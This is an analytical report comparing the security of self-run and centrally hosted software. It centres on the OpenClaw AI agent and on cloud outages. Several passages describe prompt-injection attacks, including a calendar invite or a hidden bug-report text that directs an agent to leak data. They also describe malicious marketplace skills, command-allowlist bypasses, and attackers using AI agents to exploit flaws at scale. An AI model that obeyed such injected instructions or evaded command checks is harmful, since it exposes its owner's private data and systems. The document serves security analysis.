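The best-documented case is OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines and talk to through messaging apps. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it as a weekend project in November 2025, under the name Clawdbot. It was briefly called Moltbot before becoming OpenClaw on 29 January 2026. By May, more than 360,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred it, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). Stars measure interest better than use, but few programs have gained so many so quickly.

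*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes how OpenClaw works. Suppose the owner sends a WhatsApp message asking the agent to move a dentist appointment. A WhatsApp adapter checks that the sender is on a list of permitted people and passes the message to the gateway, which connects all the other parts. The agent software adds the earlier conversation and the instructions from any installed add-ons, then sends everything to a language model. If the model replies with a command, the gateway forwards it to a process on the owner's computer. That process checks the command against a list of permitted commands and runs it, either in a container meant to isolate it from the rest of the machine or directly, with access to the owner's files.

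The owner therefore controls the data, the hosting and the agent, and can run an open-weight model on the same machine or use a hosted one such as Claude or GPT.

An agent like this can read private data, reads text written by strangers, and can communicate with the outside world. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". It is dangerous because a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's text in one stream and cannot reliably tell which to obey. In the shared calendar described earlier, a stranger might send an invitation whose description asks the assistant to list the owner's appointments for the next month in its reply. If the assistant does so, the stranger gets the appointments without having to break into the owner's system.

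Removing any one of the three abilities would prevent this theft. For example, an agent cannot leak the diary if it has no access to it or no way to send anything. But an assistant that answers invitations needs all three abilities, so its makers can only limit each one.

Hosted assistants have the same weakness. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a specially written email expose data without the user clicking on anything. OpenClaw differs mainly in that a successful attacker can do more. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) explains that a typical installation lets the agent run commands, read and write files and use the network by default. A hidden instruction could therefore install a program as well as leak private data.

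### What researchers found in the code

Between 31 January and 15 April 2026, researchers filed 470 security advisories against OpenClaw, about six a day. An advisory reports a flaw, whether or not anyone has used it in an attack. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit. Another 150 arrived in the last twelve days of February, while developers were still merging fixes for the first batch.

Just over half of the advisories concerned the gateway and the messaging adapters. Some of the 15 adapters recognised the owner by details that people can change on the messaging platform, so a stranger could pass as the owner. Another 77 concerned the check on commands. OpenClaw compared the text of each command with its list, but the same command can be written in many ways, so an abbreviated option or an added line break was enough to get a forbidden command past the check. Only 11 advisories concerned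 the text that the model reads, which is the route for attacks that exploit the lethal trifecta.

Most of these were therefore fairly ordinary programming mistakes, and a second study found a similar pattern. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* 2026) sorted 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw into standard categories of software weakness. The most common were failures of access control, exposure of sensitive data, injection and unsafe execution. They did not confirm that attackers could exploit each reported weakness. OpenClaw also had no security response team in its first months, according to a comparison of agent platforms by Li, Shu and colleagues (*ASTELD*, 2026).

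A company might not have done better. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), security researchers at IBM, describe trying to break into two proprietary agent products in 2025. One was an assistant that fixes bugs in software projects. The researchers hid instructions in a bug report, using formatting that made the text invisible to human reviewers but not to the assistant. They also got past the assistant's list of permitted commands, in much the same way as people got past OpenClaw's. The assistant's developers had banned one option of a search command but overlooked another that also runs programs.

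Once inside, the testers could reach storage holding copies of other subscribers' projects. A similar break-in to a self-run copy of OpenClaw exposes only its owner and the accounts they have connected. Two products are far too few to compare how often the two kinds of software fail, but stricter coding standards and formal review had not prevented the same mistakes here.

### Add-ons from strangers

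OpenClaw users can extend their agents with "skills", which combine code with written instructions for the agent. They download most of these from a marketplace called ClawHub. Anyone with a GitHub account can upload a skill, and the second most downloaded one lets agents find and install others by themselves, according to *VeriGrey* (2026).

Within days, criminals had posted 14 fake skills disguised as tools for trading cryptocurrency (Fortune, 2026). The security firm Koi Security then examined 2,857 skills and found that 341, or 12%, were malicious. Later reports put the total at 1,184, but the share didn't necessarily rise, because the marketplace was also growing and held more than 56,000 skills by July.

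OpenClaw treats the instructions in a skill as if they came from the owner, so a malicious skill can instruct the agent to fetch and run something harmful. It doesn't need to exploit a programming error. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a skill that did this without passing through the check on commands.

OpenClaw is less decentralised than it looks, because thousands of separate owners rely on one marketplace, ClawHub. ClawHub could review skills before publishing them but did not require such reviews, so it failed to use the central control it had. Reviewing skills would give ClawHub some power over what owners can easily install, but far less than a hosted provider has, because owners could still install skills from elsewhere.

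### How many copies were open to the internet?

Published counts of exposed copies range from under a hundred to more than 600,000. Much of the difference comes from what people counted and when. In *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*, fanweixiao reports the highest count, 605,904, while also promoting a service for running agents securely. The table below omits this count because it is weak evidence.

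The earliest figure, recounted in Xcitium's *ClawdBot Security Flaw Exposes 900+ AI Gateways Worldwide* (2026), comes from the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly, who searched for the title of OpenClaw's control page. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) also searched by title. Modat's *Moltbot Unmasked* (2026) started from machines that announce their presence on a network and tested which control pages opened. Cruz, in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, describes the security company Bitsight's daily scans of the program's usual port. SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* matched the small icon that browsers show beside a page's title. Two later counts used Censys data. One appears in CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), and Claw Times (2026) reports the other from an interview with Etay Maor of the security company Cato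 Networks.

| Date in 2026 | Source of the count | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January | O'Reilly, in Xcitium | Control pages with the original title | Over 900 |
| 28 January | Modat | Machines announcing themselves; those with a reachable control page | 1,487; 88 |
| 31 January | Censys | Control pages with either of two titles | 21,639 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | Different copies seen at any time in the period | Over 30,000 |
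| About 9 February | SecurityScorecard | Matches for the icon | 40,214 |
| Late March | Maor, in Claw Times | One live search, with no query published | Almost 500,000 |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | Copies answering on four ports that day | 63,070 |

The last two counts differ by a factor of eight, although they used the same company's data within days of each other. CyberDesserts published its query, so anyone can see what it counted, and its figure is the better guide to how many copies were reachable at the end of March. Its inference that exposure had fallen by 53% from a February peak of 135,000 is shaky, because the peak came from SecurityScorecard, which uses its own scanner and definitions.

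Censys found that most of the control pages it could reach still required an access token, so an exposed page is not necessarily an open one. Qi and colleagues describe the 900 copies in the earliest figure as having no authentication, but according to HackingPassion, O'Reilly found only eight completely open control panels among more than 1,800. But a token gives little protection if it is easy to guess, and Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as a token.

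The sources disagree about whether OpenClaw or its owners are to blame for the exposure. SecurityScorecard says that OpenClaw accepts connections from the whole internet by default, while Censys says that it accepts them only from its own computer. Cruz's account of the installation makes Censys's version more likely. During installation, the owner chooses where the program listens for connections, and if they open it to outside connections, it blocks insecure ones with an error message. Many owners wanted to reach their assistant from a phone, so they looked for a way around the block. One method is to install a forwarding program on the same machine. OpenClaw then trusts every visitor, because it trusts connections from its own machine and the forwarded ones appear to come from there.

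None of these scans measured how many copies somebody broke into. Attackers were looking for them, though, and a decoy copy set up by one group of researchers received its first probes within minutes. In February, a seller on a criminal forum asked $25,000 for access to a British chief executive's computer. The seller advertised the executive's OpenClaw as the main attraction because it held private conversations, passwords for other services and a way into the company's database. Criminals also use the software to attack others. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an attacker who used OpenClaw and Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to exploit a single flaw on a large scale, with more than 900 confirmed successes.

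### What an insurer's records add

Insurance claims provide information about losses that scans and advisories mostly lack. Insurers also know how many of their customers had no trouble, which makes it possible to calculate rates.

At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 100,000 policy years (a policy year is one firm insured for one year). In 2025, attackers got in through virtual private networks (VPNs), which let staff connect to an office network from outside, in 73% of ransomware claims with a known entry point, up from 38% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. These figures show where attackers concentrate, but not how risky a VPN is, because they leave out the firms that had one and came to no harm.

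At-Bay's *VPNs from Cisco and Citrix Riskiest Products for Ransomware* (2025) reports that firms with a VPN on their own premises were nearly four times as likely to suffer ransomware as firms with a cloud VPN or none. Because firms with no VPN may have no office network worth attacking, grouping them with cloud VPN users means the comparison does not show whether cloud VPNs are safer.

The firms may also differ in size. According to the 2026 report, insured firms with revenues above $100 million made ransomware claims about 5.5 times as often in 2024 as those with revenues below $25 million. If large firms are more likely to keep a VPN device on their premises, which seems plausible, size could explain a good part of the fourfold difference. At-Bay mentions no adjustment for size or industry in its account of its methods.

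At-Bay sells round-the-clock monitoring by human experts and promotes the service throughout the report, so its claim that monitoring works calls for the most caution. All the victims of the Akira ransomware group that escaped full encryption had such monitoring, but At-Bay doesn't say how many monitored victims were encrypted anyway. It also reports that none of its own monitoring customers made an Akira claim, but doesn't say how many it has. At-Bay's commercial interest is less of a concern for the VPN finding, since an insurer loses money if it misjudges which equipment is dangerous.

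Akira's ransomware attacks are an example of a common-cause failure among separate owners. The group accounted for more than 40% of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025, and in 86% of its attacks the victim had a device made by one company, SonicWall. Being small did not protect firms, because the attackers looked for the device and attacked whichever firms had it. These firms ran the devices themselves, but a vendor controlled the code. At-Bay's data is therefore evidence about self-hosting a company's closed product, and may not apply to open software that its users can inspect and repair.

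### When the maker's own copy is safe

SharePoint, Microsoft's program for sharing documents within an organisation, allows a more direct comparison because Microsoft offers it both as a hosted service and as software that customers run themselves. In July 2025, attackers broke into self-run SharePoint servers around the world. The security firm Eye Security counted more than 400 compromised systems. Microsoft said the hosted version was not affected.

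Slow patching was only part of the problem. Microsoft had published fixes on 8 July, but they were incomplete and attackers found a way round them, so even customers who had installed them at once were vulnerable until Microsoft released better ones about two weeks later. The attackers had also stolen cryptographic keys from some servers and could use them to return after the owner had installed the new fix. Owners also had to replace their keys, a step that a small organisation without security staff is likely to miss.

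In this case the hosted version was clearly safer. But customers who ran SharePoint themselves had the burdens of decentralisation with few of the benefits, because they had to install fixes that only Microsoft could write.

### Packages that everybody shares

Anyone can write a fix for open-source code, but users also have to trust many strangers, because a modern program may contain hundreds of packages, many of them written by volunteers. In September 2025, a fake security email tricked the maintainer of several popular JavaScript packages into giving up a password. The attackers then published altered versions designed to redirect cryptocurrency payments. The affected packages were normally downloaded more than two billion times a week. However, the altered versions were available for only about two hours, and the attackers seem to have made very little money.

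A worm called Shai-Hulud followed within days. It stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their packages, which then infected other developers. It reached more than 500 packages. In March 2026, attackers took over the account of a maintainer of axios, another very widely used package, and published versions that gave them remote control of the machines that installed it.

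Central providers use the same packages, so these attacks threaten them as well as people who run their own software. The attacks complicate the usual advice to update as quickly as possible. The packages altered in September 2025 endangered people who updated immediately, but anyone who waited a day was safe. Some package managers now let users refuse any version less than a few days old. This helps protect against malicious updates that others discover quickly, but it also delays urgent fixes.

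### More flaws than people can fix

Owners also have far more security updates to install than they did a year ago. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, but that share has stayed roughly constant, so the number they exploit has roughly doubled too.

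Finding a flaw is now much easier than getting it fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes VulnCheck's review of a public list of flaws that Anthropic's AI had found. The list showed 217 as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers. Some of the 4,866 may have unrecorded fixes, but the backlog is clearly large.

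Owners still have to install a fix once it exists, and OpenClaw gives some idea of how long that takes. Its developers fixed three serious flaws on 29 January, in a version that also carried the program's new name. About eleven days later, SecurityScorecard examined 23,505 live control pages and found that only 22% showed the new name. The rest were probably running older, vulnerable versions. With an average delay of 30 days, the earlier model of patch delays would leave 69% of copies unpatched by then. OpenClaw's owners did slightly worse, even though many had installed the program only days before.

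### Abuse on volunteer-run social networks

Owners of a social network server face a different burden, because some of the harm comes from their own users and from users of other servers. Thousands of people and organisations, many of them unpaid, run servers using Mastodon, which is software for a federated social network. When someone posts, their server sends copies to their followers' servers. It can delete the original and request that the other servers delete their copies, but it cannot force them to. An owner's main sanction against a badly run server is to stop exchanging messages with it, which also cuts off that server's innocent users.

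In *Child Safety on Federated Social Media* (2023), David Thiel and Renée DiResta of Stanford report scanning about 325,000 posts from the most prominent Mastodon servers over two days. They found 112 matches with known images of child sexual abuse, the first within five minutes. They did not scan a central platform in the same way, so the rates cannot be compared. Large platforms automatically compare uploaded images with databases of known abuse material, and the study identifies Mastodon's lack of a built-in check of this kind as a practical cause of the problem.

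Someone could add the check to the software, but getting every server to use it is harder, because the organisations that hold the databases have to decide which operators to trust, and a volunteer with 200 users has little time to apply. The non-profit IFTAS tried to offer checking as a shared service for small servers, but it ran short of money and announced in 2025 that it would close the service. Supporting a service like this is a fairly clear opportunity for funders of decentralised software, since one service could protect many servers without taking over their other decisions.

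Spam attacks in February 2024 had a simpler remedy. The attackers automatically created accounts on small Mastodon servers that let anybody join and whose administrators had stopped paying attention, then used those accounts to flood the rest of the network. Mastodon's developers changed the software so that a server starts requiring approval for new members if no moderator has been active for a week. Operators can still choose to run an open server.

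### Which weaknesses would a central provider remove?

If a company ran the same software for everybody, OpenClaw's command check would still be faulty, as IBM's tests of proprietary agents suggest, and the lethal trifecta would still be dangerous. The one-letter password is a poor default that a few lines of code could correct, whoever ran the software. The ClawHub marketplace already had the power to review submissions but chose not to.

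Other weaknesses would mostly disappear if a single company ran the software. A company can install a fix for all its customers in a day, replace stolen keys without waiting for each customer to notice, and delete an abusive image everywhere on its service. Separate owners can only ask one another to do these things. Better programming can reduce these weaknesses of decentralisation but probably not remove them.

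A third group lies between the two. Self-run agents tend to have free access to the owner's whole computer because that is the easiest way to make them useful at home. Li and colleagues compared eight agent platforms and found none that combined local-first deployment with the level of security that large companies expect. They treat this as a gap that somebody could fill, and their survey of more than 50 programs derived from OpenClaw found that security was one of the things developers were concentrating on. But the gap could also mean that the combination is expensive, and with only eight young platforms to compare, it is too early to tell.

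### Do the usual remedies work?

Automatic updates have the longest record of protecting software that users run themselves. WordPress, a program that runs a large share of the world's websites, has installed minor security updates automatically since 2013. In January 2017 its developers fixed a serious flaw and waited about a week before announcing it, so that most sites would already be safe. Attackers then defaced more than a million pages on sites that had not updated. Automatic updates can therefore protect a very large number of separately owned sites, provided that owners leave them switched on and trust the developers who send them. No such system covered all copies of OpenClaw, so each owner had to update their own.

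For agents, the most common technical proposal is sandboxing, which means confining a program to limit the damage it can do. Buterin sandboxes his own AI system, and Akhond and colleagues found that isolation was one of seven kinds of advice in users' discussions of OpenClaw. The evidence so far mostly shows the risks of weak sandboxes. OpenClaw could run commands in a container, but the container's strength depended on whoever configured it, and researchers filed 39 advisories about the boundary, 16 of them rated high or critical. The proprietary products that IBM tested also used containers, but the testers could still connect from inside them to outside servers. Nobody has yet compared break-ins among owners who sandbox their agents properly and owners who don't.

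The DARPA contest mentioned earlier showed that AI can already write fixes, but its ability to get them onto neglected machines is almost untested. An owner's agent could in principle read each new advisory, install the update and check that everything still works, which would remove much of the delay that makes running one's own software dangerous. However, the agent would need permission to change software on its owner's computer after reading text from the internet, so an attacker who wrote a convincing advisory might get it to install anything.

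## Failures and abuses at central providers

A central provider can already change its customers' software without asking them, which is the power that owners would need to give such an agent. This power has caused some of the largest computer failures on record. It also lets the provider, or a government that can give the provider orders, block people's access.

### One change reaches everyone

CrowdStrike sells security software that protects other organisations' computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that did not fix machines that had already crashed and could no longer start normally. Staff had to restart many of them by hand and delete the file, which took some organisations days. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights.

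CrowdStrike's customers ran these machines themselves. They could choose to stay on an older version of the program, but that setting did not delay configuration files, so machines on older versions crashed too. CrowdStrike therefore had central control of the code even though hosting was decentralised. It has since started releasing configuration files in stages and letting customers delay them.

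Cloudflare, which filters traffic for roughly a fifth of the world's websites, had two similar failures in late 2025. On 18 November, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that its servers use to recognise automated visitors. The file exceeded a fixed limit, and the program that read it crashed. Cloudflare's system produced a new file every five minutes, and at first only some of these files were bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Staff initially suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

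On 5 December, Cloudflare's engineers were hurrying to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular website-building toolkit. They sent one change to the whole network within seconds, without first trying it on a small part, and it triggered an old bug. Sites carrying about 28% of Cloudflare's traffic returned errors for 25 minutes. Protecting customers quickly may have been worth the outage, since attackers were already exploiting the React flaw and many site owners would have taken weeks to patch it themselves.

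### Why recovery can take longer than the repair

Amazon's cloud failure of October 2025 began in the system that tells other programs where to find DynamoDB, a widely used database service. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that several copies of an updating program ran independently so that the system would keep working if one failed. One copy, running unusually slowly, overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set because it was out of date, which left no addresses. Staff had to repair this manually because the automation could not.

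They restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with many of them and tried to reconnect to all of them at once. The attempts took so long that they expired and went back into the queue. Eventually the system stopped making progress, whereas a longer queue in the calendar model only delayed repairs. Amazon had no established procedure for this, and engineers eventually restricted new work and restarted parts of the system.

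Slack and Snapchat were among the services affected, according to ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025). The outage-reporting site Downdetector received about 17 million reports, a count of complaints rather than people. Amazon divides its cloud into regions partly to contain such failures, and customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still reach those copies. But the regions were not fully isolated, because a defect in another database service, Redshift, sent some identity checks from every region to the failed region in Virginia.

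The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 was worse. In July, Microsoft had updated the gateway servers that pass traffic to its email service. The update passed its tests and ran worldwide for over three months. But the tests had concentrated on machines with fewer processor cores, and the defect was more severe on newer machines with more cores (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). According to Microsoft's final report (2026), three conditions exposed the defect on 12 November: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams meeting service had moved to the email gateways, and North American use was at its peak. When a server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next, which then failed in the same way. Within two hours, over 80% of the gateway servers were down.

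Releasing an update in stages does not protect against a defect that causes no trouble until the load changes. Microsoft could not fix the problem by reversing its latest change, because the cause was months old. Engineers wrote a new update while queued traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they came back online.

The main disruption to Microsoft 365 lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of the final report. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) reports that some emails never arrived. Doctors in some places could not send patients updates about their medication, according to a press report quoted in Tsai's *Microsoft Outage* (2026). Administrators also lost access to Microsoft's tools for managing their own machines. McMillan's *What's Behind the String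 of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* (2026) reports that more than 450 million users could not send or receive email. That is probably an upper limit, because some customers had partial or intermittent access.

The defect was in a configuration used only by Microsoft's hosted email, not in standard Windows. Organisations running their own mail servers on standard Windows avoided it, the reverse of what happened with SharePoint in 2025, but they still couldn't email correspondents whose mail Microsoft hosted.

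A small firm whose own mail server breaks for two days every year loses more time on average than a Microsoft customer who goes without email for one day a year (about 0.3% of the year). The provider may well do better, then, on a simple count of lost hours. The comparison may change if losses are squared, as in the calendar model, and the medical messages are a reason to count them that way. A clinic whose email fails can ask a neighbouring clinic to pass on a message, but only if the neighbour's email still works.

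### The November cluster

Other failures followed within days. On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. Richardson (2026), in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*, reports that a newly installed router had overwhelmed the network. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations that day but said the stop did not cause all of them, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). Richardson puts the number at nearly 20,000. JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) also had failures by 17 November.

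Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report for the Associated Press that the government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures. The known causes look unrelated: a software bug at the bank, an internal update at Apple, and a router at the FAA. After the Microsoft outage, journalists probably also reported failures that they would have ignored in a quieter week.

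Separate failures can still share a background condition. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and organisations were rushing to install the fixes. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the NSA's outage on this patching, after which some systems did "not come back up". If AI keeps increasing the number of urgent fixes, providers will have to make more changes with less testing. Those who run their own software face the same pressure, but their mistakes stop only their own systems.

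| Failure | Affected | Duration | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | About 8.5 million machines | File live for 78 minutes, repairs took days | Many owners repaired machines by hand |
| Amazon, October 2025 | About 17 million reports to Downdetector | About 14.5 hours | Staff restored addresses and restarted systems |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Much of the traffic to a fifth of websites | About 3 hours, full recovery in 6 | Staff replaced the file |
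| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | 28% of its traffic | 25 minutes | Staff reversed the change |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Up to 450 million users | Almost 24 hours | Engineers wrote a new update |
| FAA, November 2026 | Up to 12,462 flights, by its own count | Over 4 hours | Staff restored the network and halted router installations |

### Keys that open many doors

A weakness in shared access can put as many customers at risk as an outage affects, without any of them noticing. Organisations use Microsoft's Entra ID to keep directories of their staff accounts and permissions, and whoever controls a directory can usually reach the organisation's email and files. In July 2025 the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that he could have taken over the directory of almost any Entra ID customer in the world.

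The flaw, CVE-2025-55241, came from combining two old parts of the system. Microsoft's services used undocumented "actor tokens" to act for users when communicating with each other. An older interface accepted these tokens without properly checking which customer they came from. An attacker could request a token in their own test directory and use it to pose as an administrator in another customer's directory. The victim's security settings would not have stopped this, and reading the directory would have left no record in the victim's logs.

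Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft fixed it within days without customers having to install anything. Nearly every organisation using the service could have been a victim, but Microsoft said it found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. That assurance is some evidence, since Microsoft could search its own records, though customers had very little means of checking it.

In August 2025, attackers stole data from companies that used Drift, Salesloft's AI chat assistant for websites. Many companies had connected Drift to their customer records at Salesforce, and Drift held tokens that let it into those records without a password. The attackers had got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, and later reached the place where Drift kept its tokens. From 8 to 18 August, they used the tokens to copy data from Salesforce. Google's security researchers estimated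 that the theft could have affected more than 700 organisations. Several were security companies, including Cloudflare, which found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data.

Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all the Drift tokens on 20 August. This stopped the theft everywhere but could not recover the copied data, so customers had to search it for passwords and keys that needed replacing.

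The thieves who broke into Drift got the tokens of hundreds of organisations at once, while a break-in to a self-run agent exposes one owner's tokens. AI assistants will make central collections of tokens more common, because an assistant needs access to a person's other accounts to be useful. Keeping the tokens on each user's device would avoid this danger without requiring the user to host everything else.

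### What insurance claims leave out

Insurance claims measure some of these losses. Willis' *Getting value from cyber insurance* (2026) analyses around 5,500 claims from 2013 to January 2026, on which insurers paid about $1 billion. Incidents that began at a supplier made up 42% of ransomware notifications but only 5% of the costs, according to Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026). Direct attacks on an organisation's own systems made up the other 58% of notifications and 95% of the costs, so on average they cost nearly 14 times as much per notification.

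This is evidence in favour of relying on suppliers. When ransomware hits a firm's payroll company, the firm may pay its staff late but its own computers still work, whereas a direct attack on the firm can stop all its operations.

The figures don't show that hosted software is 14 times safer. Like At-Bay's figures on entry points, they leave out firms that had no incident. When an attack on a supplier also harms its customers, the supplier's own claim would presumably count as a direct one. Ransomware is also the category in which suppliers look best. Third parties were responsible for nearly half of data breach losses, though not all of them were software companies. SecurityBrief Asia reports that half of the third parties behind breaches were in IT, technology or telecoms, and 17% were financial institutions.

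The ransomware figures do not include most of the outages described above, because no one demanded a ransom. Many insurance policies also pay for lost business only after a waiting period, often eight to twelve hours, and both Cloudflare failures ended sooner.

A more serious problem is that thirteen years of claims may not include the worst kind of event. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance of an attack through a very large provider that would cost the insurers in Willis's data $10 billion. The chance of seeing no such attack in thirteen years would be 77%. But its expected cost would be $200 million a year, more than twice the roughly $77 million a year that the insurers paid, so the claims would probably leave out most of the risk.

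A smaller event than that could change Willis's percentages. A single attack through a supplier would raise suppliers' share of the costs from 5% to half if it cost nine-tenths as much as all the ransomware in the data. In 2017, attackers spread the destructive NotPetya program through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. A White House estimate put the damage at $10 billion, though insurers paid for only part of it. Willis warns about single suppliers whose failure would hit many organisations.

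Claims data and lists of past outages cannot show how likely a failure several times larger than any so far is. The Entra ID flaw is more informative because it created a real opportunity for such a failure, and an honest researcher happened to report it.

### A government order that withdrew two models

The failures described so far were accidents or crimes, but central control also allows somebody to stop a service on purpose, as the American government did in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models and access to them unprecedented.

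Although the order concerned foreigners, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, perhaps because it could not reliably check its users' nationality. In late June the government allowed a limited release to trusted organisations. It then lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored global access on 1 July, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Users went without the models for up to 19 days.

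Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) report in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that officials feared military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced models. The episode is encouraging for anyone who thinks, like Bostrom, that some technology may be too dangerous for general use. A single letter to Anthropic withdrew a possibly dangerous tool from everyone, and officials could restore access when they were satisfied. They could not have recalled the copies if Anthropic had published the models for download.

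Other facts about the same events would worry someone who shares Buterin's fears. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes. A Commerce Department official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). When officials lifted the restrictions, it was unclear what had changed (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). A government could send the same kind of letter to punish a company, or to put pressure on a foreign country whose hospitals used the company's models.

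Both readings are reasonable because the power to withdraw a model is the same whatever the motive. The difference is who may use it, for what reasons and with what review. Publishing the criteria and allowing a quick appeal to a court would make abuse harder while preserving most of the protection. However, the reason for a withdrawal may sometimes need to stay secret if it is a method of attack that others could copy.

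The order may also have effects beyond the 19 days. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, even though a June executive order disclaims one. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at just the government's request. A company that has seen a competitor's models disappear overnight has a strong reason to agree to such requests.

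The harm to users depended on how much else they had made dependent on the model. Someone with a local-first calendar whose assistant used Fable 5 would have kept all their appointments and lost only the assistant. They could have switched to another company's model if the calendar's makers had allowed for that. This protection costs much less than running a capable model at home and does not require anyone to release dangerous models to the public.

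### Competition as a restraint

Providers also change the rules for their own reasons. In September 2023 Unity, whose software many developers use to make video games, announced that it would charge a fee each time someone installed a successful game. The fee would have applied to games already on sale, whose makers had set prices without expecting it. Developers protested and some moved to other tools, including the open-source Godot. Unity softened the plan within two weeks and abandoned the fee a year later.

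Reddit's users had less success the same year. Reddit began charging outside developers for access to its posts, and the maker of Apollo, a popular app for reading the site, said this would cost him $20 million a year. Thousands of Reddit communities closed temporarily in protest, but Reddit kept its prices and Apollo shut down. A game developer can make the next game with a different tool, but an app for reading Reddit is useless on another site, and the communities couldn't take their members elsewhere.

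Competition seems to do little to prevent outages too. Nick Heer, quoted by Tsai, observes that investors "barely blinked" at Microsoft's failure and that few customers were likely to leave. Changing providers is certain to be trouble, and the next one may be no better.

Decentralised projects are also exposed to central providers, because many develop their code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. *TwoStepDemocracy* (Verlaan and Pouwelse, 2026) describes how AI-assisted programming strained the site. GitHub began planning for ten times its capacity in October 2025 and decided by February that it needed thirty times. It later tightened usage limits for its AI assistant and paused new sign-ups for several paid plans. GitHub was rationing a scarce resource, and there is no sign that it meant harm. But projects that depended on these services had no say in these decisions, even if their own software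 had no central controller.

### Courts and contracts

Legal action can work quickly when a customer has the means to sue. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for the services and that European sanctions did not bind an Indian company. Microsoft restored the services within days, before the court ruled.

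Regulators have also restrained companies that pass on data. General Motors collected drivers' precise locations through their cars, as often as every three seconds, and sold driving data that insurers could use to raise premiums. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement banning the company from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. By then the company had already sold the data, and many drivers had not known that anyone was collecting it.

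But a court can also make a provider keep or hand over private data. In May 2025 a judge in the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected, but the requirement lasted until late September. In November the judge ordered the company to give the newspaper's side 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Because one company held the conversations, a dispute over news articles could affect people who had nothing to do with it, even if everyone involved acted in good faith.

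The preservation order exempted OpenAI's enterprise customers, and some developers whose contracts said that the company would keep no data. Anthropic also treated customers differently depending on their contracts. In August 2025 it told consumers that it would train models on their conversations unless they opted out, but the change did not affect customers on its commercial terms.

Contracts help much less after an outage. Delta put its losses from the CrowdStrike failure at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract limited its liability to single-digit millions. In May 2025, a Georgia judge allowed most of Delta's case to continue, including a claim of gross negligence. Risk & Insurance's *Ransomware and Third-Party Vendors Drive Highest Cyber Insurance Losses, Willis Report Finds* passes on the sensible advice to settle who is liable before an incident, but a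 small firm that signs a provider's standard terms has little chance of changing them.

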